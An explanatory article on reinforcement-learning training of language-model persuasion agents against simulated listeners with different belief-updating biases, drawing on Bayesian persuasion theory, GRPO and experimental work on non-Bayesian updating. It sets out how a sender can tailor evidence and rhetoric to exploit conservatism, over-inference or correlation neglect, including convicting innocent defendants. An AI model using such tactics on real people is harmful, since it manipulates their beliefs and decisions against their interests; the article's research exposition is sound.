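# Training persuasion and negotiation agents against simulated people with different biases

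## How an AI agent is trained to persuade a simulated person

Persuasion training uses reinforcement learning to make a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, better at changing what someone believes or does. In reinforcement learning, the model produces text, the text receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numerical settings that determine its output) to make text like the high-scoring examples more likely. A score for persuasion has to come from a listener, and researchers rarely hire people to read thousands of drafts. Instead, they use a second language model to simulate the listener, prompt it to rate how strongly the listener believes a claim after hearing the argument, and compute the score from that rating.

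An agent trained against one simulated person gets good at persuading that person, who may not resemble anybody real. Based on theory, an obvious person to simulate is one who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, the probability formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent trained this way to a lawyer who has rehearsed only against rational opponents and then meets an irrational one in court. It proposes training against a mixture of simulated people with different biases.

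### The Bayesian persuasion game

The vocabulary and the rational listener both come from economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a game between a Sender, who wants a certain outcome, and a Receiver, who makes the decision. At the start, neither knows the state ω, a fact about the world such as whether a defendant is guilty. They share a prior μ₀, the probability they give each possible state before any evidence arrives. The game then runs as follows.

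1. The Sender publicly commits to a signalling scheme π, a rule that fixes how probable each signal is in each state.
2. Chance draws the state from the prior, and the scheme generates a signal s.
3. The Receiver, who knows the scheme, sees the signal and forms a posterior, the revised probability, by Bayes' rule: μ(ω | s) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(s | ω′) μ₀(ω′), where the sum runs over all states ω′.
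4. The Receiver takes the action with the highest expected payoff under that posterior, and both players collect their payoffs.

The demanding assumption here is commitment, which means that the Sender decides how to run the investigation before knowing what it will find, and cannot hide or alter the result afterwards. A prosecutor who orders a forensic test with a known error rate is in roughly this position. Without commitment, a prosecutor who always prefers a conviction would report "guilty" whatever the investigation found, the judge would expect this, and the report would carry no information. Nobody is deceived in this game. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and restricts the theory to listeners who understand how the information was produced.

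The prosecutor is Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just decision (convicting the guilty, acquitting the innocent) and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, regardless of the truth. Their shared prior of guilt is 0.3. If the judge's posterior is p, convicting pays her p on average and acquitting pays 1 − p, so she convicts when p is 0.5 or more. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the convention is that she then does what the Sender prefers.)

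With no investigation, the judge stays at 0.3 and acquits everyone. A perfectly accurate investigation convicts the guilty and nobody else, which gives the prosecutor a conviction with probability 0.3. He can double that with a deliberately blurred one. Suppose the investigation always reports "guilty" when the defendant is guilty, and also reports "guilty" for three in seven of the innocent. Out of all defendants, the shares are then:

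| | Report "guilty" | Report "innocent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant guilty | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Defendant innocent | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Judge's posterior of guilt | 0.5 | 0 | |

A "guilty" report raises the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty to exactly 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict. She knows that she will convict 60% of defendants when only 30% are guilty. Her decisions are right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any reports, so only the prosecutor gains.

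No other scheme gets a conviction with probability above 0.6. When a Receiver knows the scheme and updates by Bayes' rule, her posteriors must average out to her prior, here 0.3. Each conviction needs a posterior of at least 0.5, and no posterior can fall below zero, so the probability of conviction times 0.5 cannot exceed 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow generalize this argument. They plot the Sender's payoff against the Receiver's posterior, then draw the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph. The curve's height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the Sender can achieve. For the prosecutor, the payoff is 0 up to a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5 and is flat afterwards. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6.

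### The training loop

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, rebuilt this game as a training environment, with language models as both Sender and Receiver. Cheng and colleagues (Zirui Cheng is first author of both papers) later moved it back into the courtroom. They took their cases from the *Proceedings of the Old Bailey*, the printed records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913, and had a language model break each trial into separate pieces of evidence. One training episode goes like this:

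1. The program picks one of 1,102 trials and gives the Sender, a small open model of seven or eight billion weights, the charge, a prior of guilt of 0.5 and some of the evidence.
2. The Sender writes out its reasoning and then an argument to the court of about 500 words. Its instructions are to present only the evidence it has in front of it.
3. The simulated Receiver, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with instructions to follow a particular updating rule, replies with a probability of guilt, a justification and a verdict.
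4. Two more rounds follow with further evidence.
5. The program subtracts the prior from the Receiver's final posterior. The difference, the belief change, is the Sender's reward. A court that ends at 0.9 yields 0.4, and the most anyone can earn is 0.5.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the Sender's weights. The Receiver's weights never change, so that from the Sender's side the Receiver is simply part of the environment.

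The training objective also includes a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which measures how far the Sender's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. It discourages the Sender from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. Cheng and You ran a similar loop on everyday controversies, but they based the Sender's reward on the Receiver's action. Their Receiver picks a stance on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and the Sender's reward is the score of that stance minus the score it could have expected from the prior alone.

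The loop borrows the game's vocabulary, but it lets the Sender's wording influence the Receiver, which the theoretical game does not. In Cheng and colleagues' version, the Receiver's instructions mention the Sender's "information structure", but the Receiver gets only a page of prose. It isn't told how likely a pawnbroker's testimony would be if the defendant were guilty, or if he were innocent. It has to guess both probabilities, and the Sender can shift its guesses by describing the pawned candlesticks more damningly.

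The gap is even plainer in the rewards. If the prior is accurate and a Bayesian judge knows the scheme, the judge's posteriors average out to the prior, so a reward of posterior minus prior averages zero whatever the Sender does. (The prosecutor above gains because the judge convicts once the probability of guilt reaches 0.5, even though the judge's average belief does not rise.) Cheng and colleagues' Senders earn clearly positive rewards on average, even against Receivers instructed to follow Bayes' rule. That can only happen if the prior of 0.5 is too low for these trials or if the simulated court misjudges the strength of the evidence. Probably both are true, and to the extent that the court misjudges the evidence, the Sender is learning rhetoric as well as what economists call information design.

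### How GRPO turns scores into learning

A raw reward is hard to interpret because a belief change of 0.3 may be an excellent result when the case is weak but a poor one when it is overwhelming. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, addresses this by having the model attempt the same prompt several times and judging each attempt against the others in its group. Cheng and colleagues use groups of four.

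In the standard form, the advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Suppose four arguments in the same burglary trial earn rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.11, so the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. The algorithm then makes the wording of the last two arguments more probable and that of the first two less probable, in proportion to the advantages.

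If all four attempts earn 0.5, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the Sender learns nothing about persuasion from that trial. Only the penalty still affects the weights, pulling them back towards the original model. This happens when the court ends up certain of guilt whatever it hears, and also when it never changes its mind. A simulated Receiver is useful for training only while it responds differently to different arguments, whether or not it resembles a human being. The comparison is also fair only if all four attempts face the same kind of Receiver. If one draft meets a stubborn court and another a credulous one, part of the difference in score comes from the courts.

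Cheng and You tried both GRPO and an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO usually uses a second network to predict the score, so it does not need the group.

### Why the listener was simulated, and why it was Bayesian

Training a Sender against people would be expensive and slow. Cheng and colleagues train each Sender for 100 steps with a batch of 16. If the batch counts trials, four attempts at each make 6,400 games per run, and at three rounds a game the Receiver has to reply 19,200 times. The crowdworkers who checked the study's evidence annotations were paid $16 an hour and took 11.2 minutes per task on average. If playing the court for one game took them as long, a single run would take about 1,200 hours of their time and cost about $19,000. Comparing two kinds of training on three models takes six runs. A large company could afford that, but the delay is a bigger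 problem because each update to the Sender has to wait for replies to the previous version.

Human answers are also noisy. Tired and fresh listeners respond differently to the same argument, and GRPO would treat that as a difference in the argument's quality. Cheng and You call human evaluation subjective and expensive, and Cheng and colleagues say that data on real decisions are too scarce and noisy to build models of people directly from them. But a model may not be an accurate substitute for a person. Cheng and You cite a 2024 finding by Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic that models' persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with human judgments.

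Cheng and You chose a rational listener for two reasons. First, Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory predicts what a skilled Sender should do against a Bayesian Receiver, so experimenters can compare the trained model's behavior with those predictions. For example, the Sender should gain most from persuasion when the Receiver starts out undecided. Second, earlier work suggests that language models approximate Bayesian inference in many settings, so an ordinary model could plausibly serve as the Receiver. For training, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

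To check the model that played the Receiver, Cheng and You had 45 crowdworkers read 149 transcripts of persuasion between two models and judge the Receiver's decisions after each round. Cheng and You concluded that the Receiver's beliefs moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But people can find a reaction reasonable without sharing it, so the ratings cannot show that a human in the Receiver's place would have moved the same way. They also concede that language models are imperfect Bayesians. The default listener was therefore a rational person in theory, but in practice its reactions depended on the particular model used.

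Cheng and colleagues' Bayesian Receiver has more explicit instructions. It must ignore framing and uninformative signals, reach the same posterior regardless of the order of the evidence, and give its own preferences no weight. If it complied perfectly, a Sender would gain nothing from learning to order its evidence well or to handle a weak witness carefully, though human advocates spend a good deal of time on both.

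### The proposal to vary the listener

In mixed training, Cheng and colleagues use the same training loop but vary the simulated person. At the start of each episode, the program draws the Receiver's updating rule at random from several families, some of which describe people who cling to their prior or overreact to evidence. The Sender isn't told about this, and the one Sender prompt they print describes the Receiver as following Bayes' rule, so the Sender can learn about the Receiver only from the scores and the conversation.

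The case for doing this rests on five premises.

1. **People are not Bayesian**, and they depart from Bayes' rule in ways regular enough to write down as formulas. If human errors were pure noise, there would be no pattern to train on.
2. **The best strategy depends on how the Receiver updates.** Otherwise whatever works on a Bayesian would work on everyone, and Bayesian-only training would be enough.
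3. **Language models can imitate the variety.** A GPT-5-mini with instructions to overreact has to behave differently from one with instructions to follow Bayes' rule, or the mixture exists only in the prompts.
4. **Training on the variety helps.** Cheng and colleagues report an average belief change 2.5% to 12% larger than after Bayesian-only training. Theory does not guarantee such a gain, even if every type of listener has its own best strategy. A Sender who cannot tell the types apart must either read them from their replies or settle for arguments that work tolerably on all of them.
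5. **The help carries over** to Receivers that were absent from training, and above all to humans. None of the Senders in Cheng and colleagues' experiments ever argued with one.

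## How people's belief updating departs from Bayes' rule

Economists and psychologists have proposed many formulas for how people depart from Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues include five updating rules in their training mixture: Bayes' rule, affine distortion, motivated updating, Grether's α-β model and explanation-based updating. They hold out three more (divisible updating, correlation neglect and a different prior) to test whether a model trained to play the Receiver can follow rules outside its training.

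One example is enough to compare all these departures from Bayes' rule. A court tries a man for stealing a watch, and before hearing any evidence it puts the probability of guilt at 0.2. A pawnbroker then testifies that the man pawned the watch, and a neighbour testifies that she saw him leave the house. Each statement is four times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, and neither witness has influenced the other.

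The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence. In that form Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the man is guilty divided by its probability if he is innocent. Here it is 4 × 4 = 16. The prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 4, so a Bayesian court ends with a probability of 0.8 that he is guilty.

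### Staying close to the prior

Affine distortion takes the Bayesian posterior ν and pulls it part of the way towards some reference belief ν*:

μ = χν* + (1 − χ)ν

The weight χ lies between 0 and 1. When the reference belief is the prior, economists call the result conservative updating. With χ = 0.5, the court then ends at 0.5, halfway between its prior of 0.2 and the Bayesian posterior of 0.8. If the court instead presumes guilt, with a reference belief of ν* = 0.9, the same χ leads it to 0.85, and it is more convinced of guilt than a Bayesian would be.

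The conservative version is common in economic theory. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, use it for people who discount advice from algorithms, such as a merchant who gets a fraud warning about an order but stays near her own first assessment. (They put the weight on the Bayesian posterior, so their 0.7 is a χ of 0.3.)

Motivated updating starts from a different psychological story. The Receiver would like to be accurate but would also like to keep a belief she is attached to, and she chooses the weight χ* that gives her the best compromise. If the belief she is attached to is her prior, the posterior is:

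μ = χ*μ₀ + (1 − χ*)ν

This is the conservative equation again, so once χ* is a fixed number, the formula doesn't distinguish a motivated Receiver from a merely cautious one. With χ* = 0.5, the court again ends at 0.5. In their mixture, Cheng and colleagues draw χ uniformly between 0.5 and 1 for both affine distortion and motivated updating. They also expect the affine Receiver to stay closer to the prior than a Bayesian would, which implies that the prior is its reference belief. Formally, then, the mixture contains the same rule twice, and only the wording of the prompts can make the two kinds of Receiver behave differently. With a prior of 0.5 and χ of at least 0.5, no evidence can raise either Receiver's posterior above 0.75, which limits what a Sender can earn from a Receiver that follows the rule.

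Motivated updating becomes a separate rule when the weight depends on the evidence. Cheng and colleagues give a formula for this in an appendix:

χ = k × (|μ₀ − ν| / M)ᵐ, cut off at 0 and 1

Here k and m are constants, and M is ν when the evidence points to guilt and 1 − ν when it points to innocence. With both constants at 1, the watch evidence gives χ = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the court's probability of guilt ends at 0.35. If the two statements had pointed just as strongly to innocence, a Bayesian's probability would have fallen to 0.015. The motivated court's χ would have been 0.19 and its probability would have fallen to 0.05, so it accepts most of the evidence that suits its starting view and resists most of the evidence against it. This asymmetry comes entirely from the prior of 0.2. With a prior of 0.5, the court would treat evidence for the two sides alike, but it would still discount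 strong evidence more than weak.

The prompting experiments use another weight, χ, which is the average strength of the prosecution evidence so far (on a scale from 0 to 1) raised to the tenth power. The Receiver, here the court, therefore becomes harder to persuade as the case against the defendant gets stronger. Two statements of strength 0.9 give χ = 0.35 and a posterior of 0.59. At a strength of 0.6, χ is under 0.01 and the court is practically Bayesian.

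### Grether's two exponents

The most widely used alternative to Bayes' rule comes from the economist David Grether. Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, wanted to test a claim by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people ignore base rates, the background frequencies that ought to set the prior. His model attaches an exponent to each part of the formula:

μ(ω | s) = π(s | ω)^β μ₀(ω)^α / Σ π(s | ω′)^β μ₀(ω′)^α

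With two states, this reduces to:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α

Bayes' rule is the case in which both exponents equal 1. Changing one at a time in the watch case gives:

| Exponent | Name | Example | Court's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| β below 1 | Under-inference: the evidence moves her too little | β = 0.5 | 0.50 |
| β above 1 | Over-inference: the evidence moves her too much | β = 2 | 0.98 |
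| α below 1 | Base-rate neglect: the prior counts too little | α = 0.5 | 0.89 |
| α above 1 | Over-weighting the prior | α = 2 | 0.50 |

Base-rate neglect raises the posterior here only because the prior was low. If the court had started at 0.8, the same α would have lowered the posterior.

If the court starts at 0.5, the prior odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so α drops out and the formula becomes posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^β. A court with severe base-rate neglect therefore gives the same answer as one that overweights its prior. Cheng and colleagues use a prior of 0.5 in all but one of their experiments. Their program draws α between 0 and 2, but the draw makes no difference if the Receiver applies the rule once to all the evidence.

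The exponent α affects the result again if the Receiver applies the rule to one piece of evidence at a time, because her belief after the first witness is then the prior for the second. Take a court that starts at 0.5 with β = 1 and α = 0.5. The pawnbroker's testimony brings the odds to 4. The court then takes the square root of those odds and multiplies it by 4 for the neighbour's testimony, which gives 8 (a probability of 0.89), where a Bayesian would have 16 (0.94). When the rule is applied this way, α controls how fast earlier evidence fades, and the order of the witnesses matters.

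People seem to update on each batch of evidence as it arrives. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), an economist's review of some fifty years of experiments, found only two papers that tested this directly. In both, people's answers depended on how the evidence was grouped. In one, people who saw ten draws one at a time reported a different probability from people who saw the same ten draws in twos or fives. So for a human listener, α probably matters even when the prior is uniform. For a simulated listener, that depends on whether the model treats its last answer as its new prior.

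Three of the courts so far have ended at exactly 0.5: the conservative one, the under-inferring one and the one that over-weights its prior. A single posterior can't tell them apart, but more witnesses of the same quality can:

| Rule, applied once to all the evidence | One witness | Two | Three | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Conservative, χ = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
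| Under-inference, β = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Over-weighted prior, α = 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Motivated, evidence-dependent weight | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Enough evidence will convince an under-inferring court of anything, but a conservative court's belief in guilt never rises above 0.6, however many witnesses appear. If that court needs 0.7 to convict, the prosecution cannot win.

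### Stories, echoes and a wrong starting point

The remaining rules concern how pieces of evidence fit together, or where the Receiver begins.

Explanation-based updating goes back to the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who argued that jurors arrange testimony into a story and judge the story. In an experiment they published in 1988, mock jurors heard the evidence from a murder trial. When the prosecution's evidence came in the order of the events and the defence's came witness by witness, 78% convicted, compared with 31% when the arrangement was reversed. The evidence was the same, so under Bayes' rule the order should have made no difference.

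Pennington and Hastie did not supply an updating formula, so Cheng and colleagues built one. It is Grether's model with α = 1 and

β = λ / sparsity, where sparsity = 1 − (number of causal links) / (K(K − 1))

K is the number of pieces of evidence, and λ sets the strength of the bias. If nothing connects the pawnbroker's statement to the neighbour's, sparsity is 1, and with λ = 1 the court follows Bayes' rule and reaches a posterior of 0.8. If the prosecutor links the statements by saying that the defendant left the house *in order to* pawn the watch, sparsity falls to 0.5, β rises to 2, and the posterior rises to 0.98.

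The formula captures only part of what Pennington and Hastie found. Their jurors heard two rival stories, and each side did better when its evidence was better arranged. The formula multiplies the whole balance of the evidence by a single β, so if the evidence slightly favours the defence, a well-told prosecution case would make the court surer of innocence. The mixture also draws λ between 1 and 10, so β is never below 1. At the average λ of 5.5, the two watch statements produce odds of about a million to one without any story.

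Correlation neglect means counting the same information twice. The Receiver multiplies the likelihood ratios of the separate pieces as though they were independent:

posterior odds = LR₁ × LR₂ × … × prior odds

For the watch evidence as described, that is correct. But if the neighbour saw nothing and is repeating what the pawnbroker told her, her statement adds no evidence and the true likelihood ratio is 4. A Bayesian then ends at a probability of 0.5, while a court that neglects the correlation still ends at 0.8.

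A Receiver with a different prior follows Bayes' rule perfectly from another starting point μ₀′:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × μ₀′ / (1 − μ₀′)

If the court privately starts at 0.1, it ends at 0.64. This update is rational, but an observer who assumes the court started at 0.2 will mistake it for under-reaction.

Divisible updating refers to rules under which the Receiver ends in the same place whether the evidence arrives all at once or in pieces. Cheng and colleagues use this version:

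μ = ν^β / (ν^β + (1 − ν)^β × (1 − μ₀)/μ₀)

The paper describes the formula with β = 1 as Bayes' rule, but in the watch case it gives 0.5 instead of 0.8, because the Bayesian posterior ν already includes the prior and the formula multiplies it in again. With β = 0.7, the value tested, the court ends at 0.40. The test uses a prior of 0.5, which removes this error but also makes the rule identical to Grether's model with the same β. The rule is then no longer new, and 0.7 is well inside the range of β the models were trained on.

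### What people do with urns and bingo cages

The formulas describe possible errors. To find out which ones people make, experimenters need problems with a known right answer, and since the 1960s they have usually used containers of coloured objects. In an early example from the psychologist Ward Edwards, one urn holds 70% red poker chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue from it. Edwards reported that most people put the probability that the chips came from the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%. The correct answer is 97%. In Grether's terms, people who answer 70% or 80% have a β between about 0.25 and 0.4.

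Benjamin combined the results of 16 papers with problems of this kind. To estimate β, he used only problems in which both containers were equally likely at the start, because α then drops out, and measured how steeply people's reported log odds rose with the correct log odds. He estimated α from problems with unequal priors. A value of 1 would be Bayesian. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | All studies | Studies that paid for accuracy |
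|---|---|---|
| β, all sample sizes | 0.20 (0.06) | 0.38 (0.03) |
| β, a single draw | 0.70 (0.06) | 0.86 (0.08) |
| α | 0.60 (0.07) | 0.43 (0.09) |

People give too little weight to both the evidence and the prior. Benjamin writes that the underweighting of evidence surprised him, because everyday life seems full of people who jump to conclusions. The two errors can partly offset each other. With the paid estimates, the watch court would reach a posterior of about 0.61, since underweighting the evidence lowers the posterior while underweighting the low prior raises it.

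Paying for accuracy moved β closer to 1 but α further from it, so carelessness alone does not explain the errors. Carelessness does add noise, since Grether (1992), in *Testing Bayes Rule and the Representativeness Heuristic*, found three times as many nonsensical or incoherent answers when he did not pay for accuracy.

In Grether's 1980 experiment, subjects saw six draws from one of two cages, A or B, and guessed which cage it was rather than stating a probability. Some could earn a bonus for a correct guess. Subjects knew the prior probability of A, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. They also knew that two-thirds of the balls in A carried a particular label, compared with half of those in B. Suppose the prior for A is 1/3 and four of the six draws carry that label. The sample has the same proportions as cage A, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.4, so the correct probability of A is 0.41 and B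 is the better guess. Someone who judges by resemblance, which Kahneman and Tversky called the representativeness heuristic, picks A instead.

Grether found that inexperienced or unpaid subjects neglected priors, as Kahneman and Tversky had predicted. The results were less clear for the other subjects. In a later study that used the same task, *The Effects of Total Sleep Deprivation on Bayesian Updating*, well-rested subjects also overweighted the evidence.

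This is compatible with Benjamin's finding that people under-infer, because a guess between two cages mostly shows how heavily someone weighs the evidence relative to the prior. A person who weights the evidence by β = 0.86 and the prior by α = 0.43 gives the evidence twice the relative weight it deserves, but still moves too little when the prior is even. A Sender facing such a person needs both numbers, because their ratio doesn't determine how far an argument will move her.

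Motivated updating has weaker support. According to Benjamin, psychologists almost unanimously find that people respond more to good news than to bad, but economists' experiments taken together are "rather muddy". He was unsure whether the asymmetry exists and, if so, under what conditions.

### One person, several rules

These findings might describe experiments better than they describe people. If the same person under-infers from poker chips drawn from a bag, over-infers from a vivid story and follows Bayes' rule at work, no single β describes her, and a Sender trained on simulated people with fixed types has trained on unrealistic people.

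Much of the evidence supports the objection. Grether concluded in 1992 that subjects appeared to switch strategy between mathematically equivalent problems depending on the data they saw, and he called the results "unsettling". People gave the prior too much weight in one of his studies and too little in another. Benjamin uses the exponents only to describe deviations from Bayes' rule, not as fixed traits. His own estimates show why, since β is 0.70 for a single draw but 0.20 across samples of all sizes.

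Kahneman and Tversky found an extreme case in 1972. They described two decks, one with two-thirds of its cards marked "a" and the other with one-third, and asked how likely it was that a sample had come from the first. For samples with 4 a's out of 6, 8 out of 12 and 40 out of 60, the median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%. The correct answers are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%. People responded to the proportion of a's and ignored the number of cards. A single β can't reproduce this, because β would have to shrink as the sample grew.

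People can update too little in some cases and too much in others. Dale Griffin and Tversky asked people to judge from twelve draws which of two sources had produced them. When the sources produced the signal 60% and 25% of the time, people who saw ten signals gave a median probability of 0.90 to the 60% source, while the correct answer was 0.999. When the rates were 60% and 50%, the median was 0.85 and the correct answer was 0.80. People barely adjusted for how different the sources were, so they under-inferred in the first case and over-inferred in the second.

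One explanation is that people use a base rate only when they think it applies to the problem. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) examined this idea in *Presentation and Content*, using a well-known puzzle in which people read a personality sketch and judge whether it describes an engineer or a lawyer. The stated proportion of engineers is relevant only if someone picked the sketch at random. The researchers suspected that whether readers use the proportion depends largely on whether they picture a random draw.

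People also differ on the same task. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two sets of experiments in which subjects judged which container a sample had come from. Bayes' rule predicted the choices better than any other single model, but a significant share of subjects gave too much weight to the sample, and others gave too much to the prior. The data therefore give some support for simulating a mixture of types, which should include a large group of near-Bayesians.

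Cheng and colleagues' mixture captures the variety in how people update, but it makes over-inference too common. They draw β uniformly between 0 and 2, so half of their Grether Receivers over-infer, as does nearly every explanation-based one, although Benjamin calls under-inference "by far the dominant direction of bias". They also fix each Receiver's rule for a whole game, whereas the experiments suggest that a person's rule shifts with the amount and form of the evidence, both of which can change between the first round of a trial and the third.

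Subjects in the bingo cage experiments also know the contents of each cage, so an experimenter can calculate the right answer and measure their error. In a courtroom, jurors have to guess how strong the evidence is. A juror who convicts on a pawnbroker's thin evidence may be over-inferring, or she may think pawnbrokers are reliable witnesses. A Sender would need different arguments to change her mind in each case.

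## Why the best way to persuade depends on how the listener updates

The second premise behind mixed training is that no single strategy works best on every kind of listener. In the Bayesian persuasion game, the judge starts with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty and convicts at 0.5 or more. If she updates by Bayes' rule, the prosecutor's best scheme produces a "guilty" report that raises her belief to exactly 0.5, and he wins 60% of cases.

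Suppose the judge is conservative and gives her prior a weight of χ = 0.2. After a "guilty" report, her belief is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46, so she acquits. She also acquits after an "innocent" report, so she never convicts under the scheme that was best for a Bayesian judge.

To persuade the conservative judge, the prosecutor has to make the report more reliable. If ν is the posterior a Bayesian would reach, this judge convicts when 0.06 + 0.8ν is at least 0.5, so ν has to be at least 0.55. The prosecutor can achieve this by reporting "guilty" for about 35% of innocent defendants instead of three in seven (43%). The report is then "guilty" with probability 0.3/0.55, or about 0.545. A Bayesian judge also convicts on that report, since 0.55 is above her threshold. The safer scheme therefore lowers the chance of conviction by about five percentage points with a Bayesian judge and raises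 it by 54.5 points with a conservative one.

The same calculation works for other updating rules. In each row of this table, the prosecutor knows the judge's rule and uses the best single report against it.

| How the judge updates | Bayesian posterior at which she convicts | Chance of conviction | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumes guilt (reference belief 0.9, χ = 0.5) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 30% |
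| Over-inference, β = 2 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 54% |
| Base-rate neglect, α = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 54% |
| Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 0.60 | 70% |
| Conservative, χ = 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 75% |
| Conservative, χ = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 87% |
| Under-inference, β = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 87% |
| Motivated, evidence-dependent weight | 0.90 | 0.33 | 97% |
| Conservative, χ above 0.71 | never | 0 | 70% |

The judge who presumes guilt convicts everyone when given a blank report, because updating itself pulls her towards her reference belief. The most conservative judges acquit even when the evidence is conclusive.

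The last column shows that a bias can protect the person who has it. A conservative judge with χ = 0.2 decides more cases correctly than a Bayesian judge, because the prosecutor has to give her better information before she will convict.

### The same problem with a different payoff

The general theory behind these numbers comes from *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022). It covers biases that, for a given prior, turn each Bayesian posterior ν into one distorted posterior D(ν), whatever report produced ν. For these biases, Kamenica and Gentzkow's method needs only one change. The Sender still chooses among schemes whose Bayesian posteriors average to the prior, but he calculates his payoff at each ν from the action the Receiver takes when she believes D(ν).

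For the conservative judge, the prosecutor's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a Bayesian posterior of 0.55 instead of 0.5. The lowest concave curve above that graph rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.55, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.3/0.55, or about 0.545.

An updating rule fits the theory if the Receiver's belief depends only on the prior and on how likely the report is in one state relative to another. De Clippel and Zhang's 2020 working paper shows that affine distortion, motivated updating, Grether's model, divisible updating and a different prior all qualify. Correlation neglect does not, because the Receiver's belief also depends on how the Sender presents the evidence. Suppose the prosecutor runs one weak test and submits ten copies of the result. A Bayesian judge counts the result once, but a judge who treats the copies as ten independent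 tests raises the likelihood ratio to the tenth power. The prosecutor can then convict 94% of defendants with a test that names 92% of the innocent as guilty. This is a different kind of strategy from the best one for a Bayesian judge, with whom copies would not help. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy and colleagues that a Sender can get close to his ideal outcome with a Receiver who neglects correlation.

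Explanation-based updating, which is part of the training mixture, falls outside the class for a similar reason. Two bodies of evidence that are equally strong overall can lead to different beliefs if one has more causal links.

How detailed the report is can also matter. With a Bayesian Receiver, the Sender loses nothing by replacing a detailed report with a plain recommendation. De Clippel and Zhang construct a case with three possible states and an over-inferring Receiver (β = 2) in which the Sender does lose. Each of two detailed reports persuades her to act, but a single report that merges them does not.

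The best timing also depends on how the listener updates. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* gives the Sender a single report. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) drops this restriction because gradual disclosure matters more when the Receiver isn't Bayesian. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2025) prove that releasing information in steps never helps against a Bayesian Receiver but does help against a conservative one in many standard settings.

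The prosecutor's game shows one way this can happen. Under the 0.55 scheme, an "innocent" report makes a Bayesian judge certain of innocence, and no later evidence can move her. A conservative judge still gives guilt a probability of 0.06. The prosecutor can therefore commit to a second investigation that would report "guilty" for any guilty defendant and for 4% of innocent ones. If the conservative judge treats 0.06 as her new prior, a "guilty" report raises her probability of guilt to 0.5. The overall conviction rate then rises from 54.5% to 56.4%, with all the extra convictions falling on innocent people.

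### What the ranking theorem compares

In the best-known result of *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang compare two Receivers who update by different rules. They prove that if each rule's distortion is invertible (it never sends two different Bayesian posteriors to the same belief), the Sender can do better with one Receiver for some sets of actions and payoffs, and better with the other for others.

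The proof uses a game in which the two Receivers reach the same belief on different evidence. The judge has a third option, to adjourn, which she takes only when her belief in guilt is exactly 0.5. A Bayesian judge adjourns when the true probability of guilt is 0.5, and the conservative judge when it is 0.55. Suppose the Sender gets 1 when she adjourns a guilty defendant's trial, loses 1.1 when she adjourns an innocent defendant's, and gets nothing from other outcomes. His average payoff from an adjournment is −0.05 with the Bayesian judge and +0.055 with the conservative one, so he prefers the conservative judge. If he instead gets 1 for an innocent defendant and loses 0.9 for a guilty one, the average payoffs are +0.05 and −0.045, and he prefers the Bayesian.

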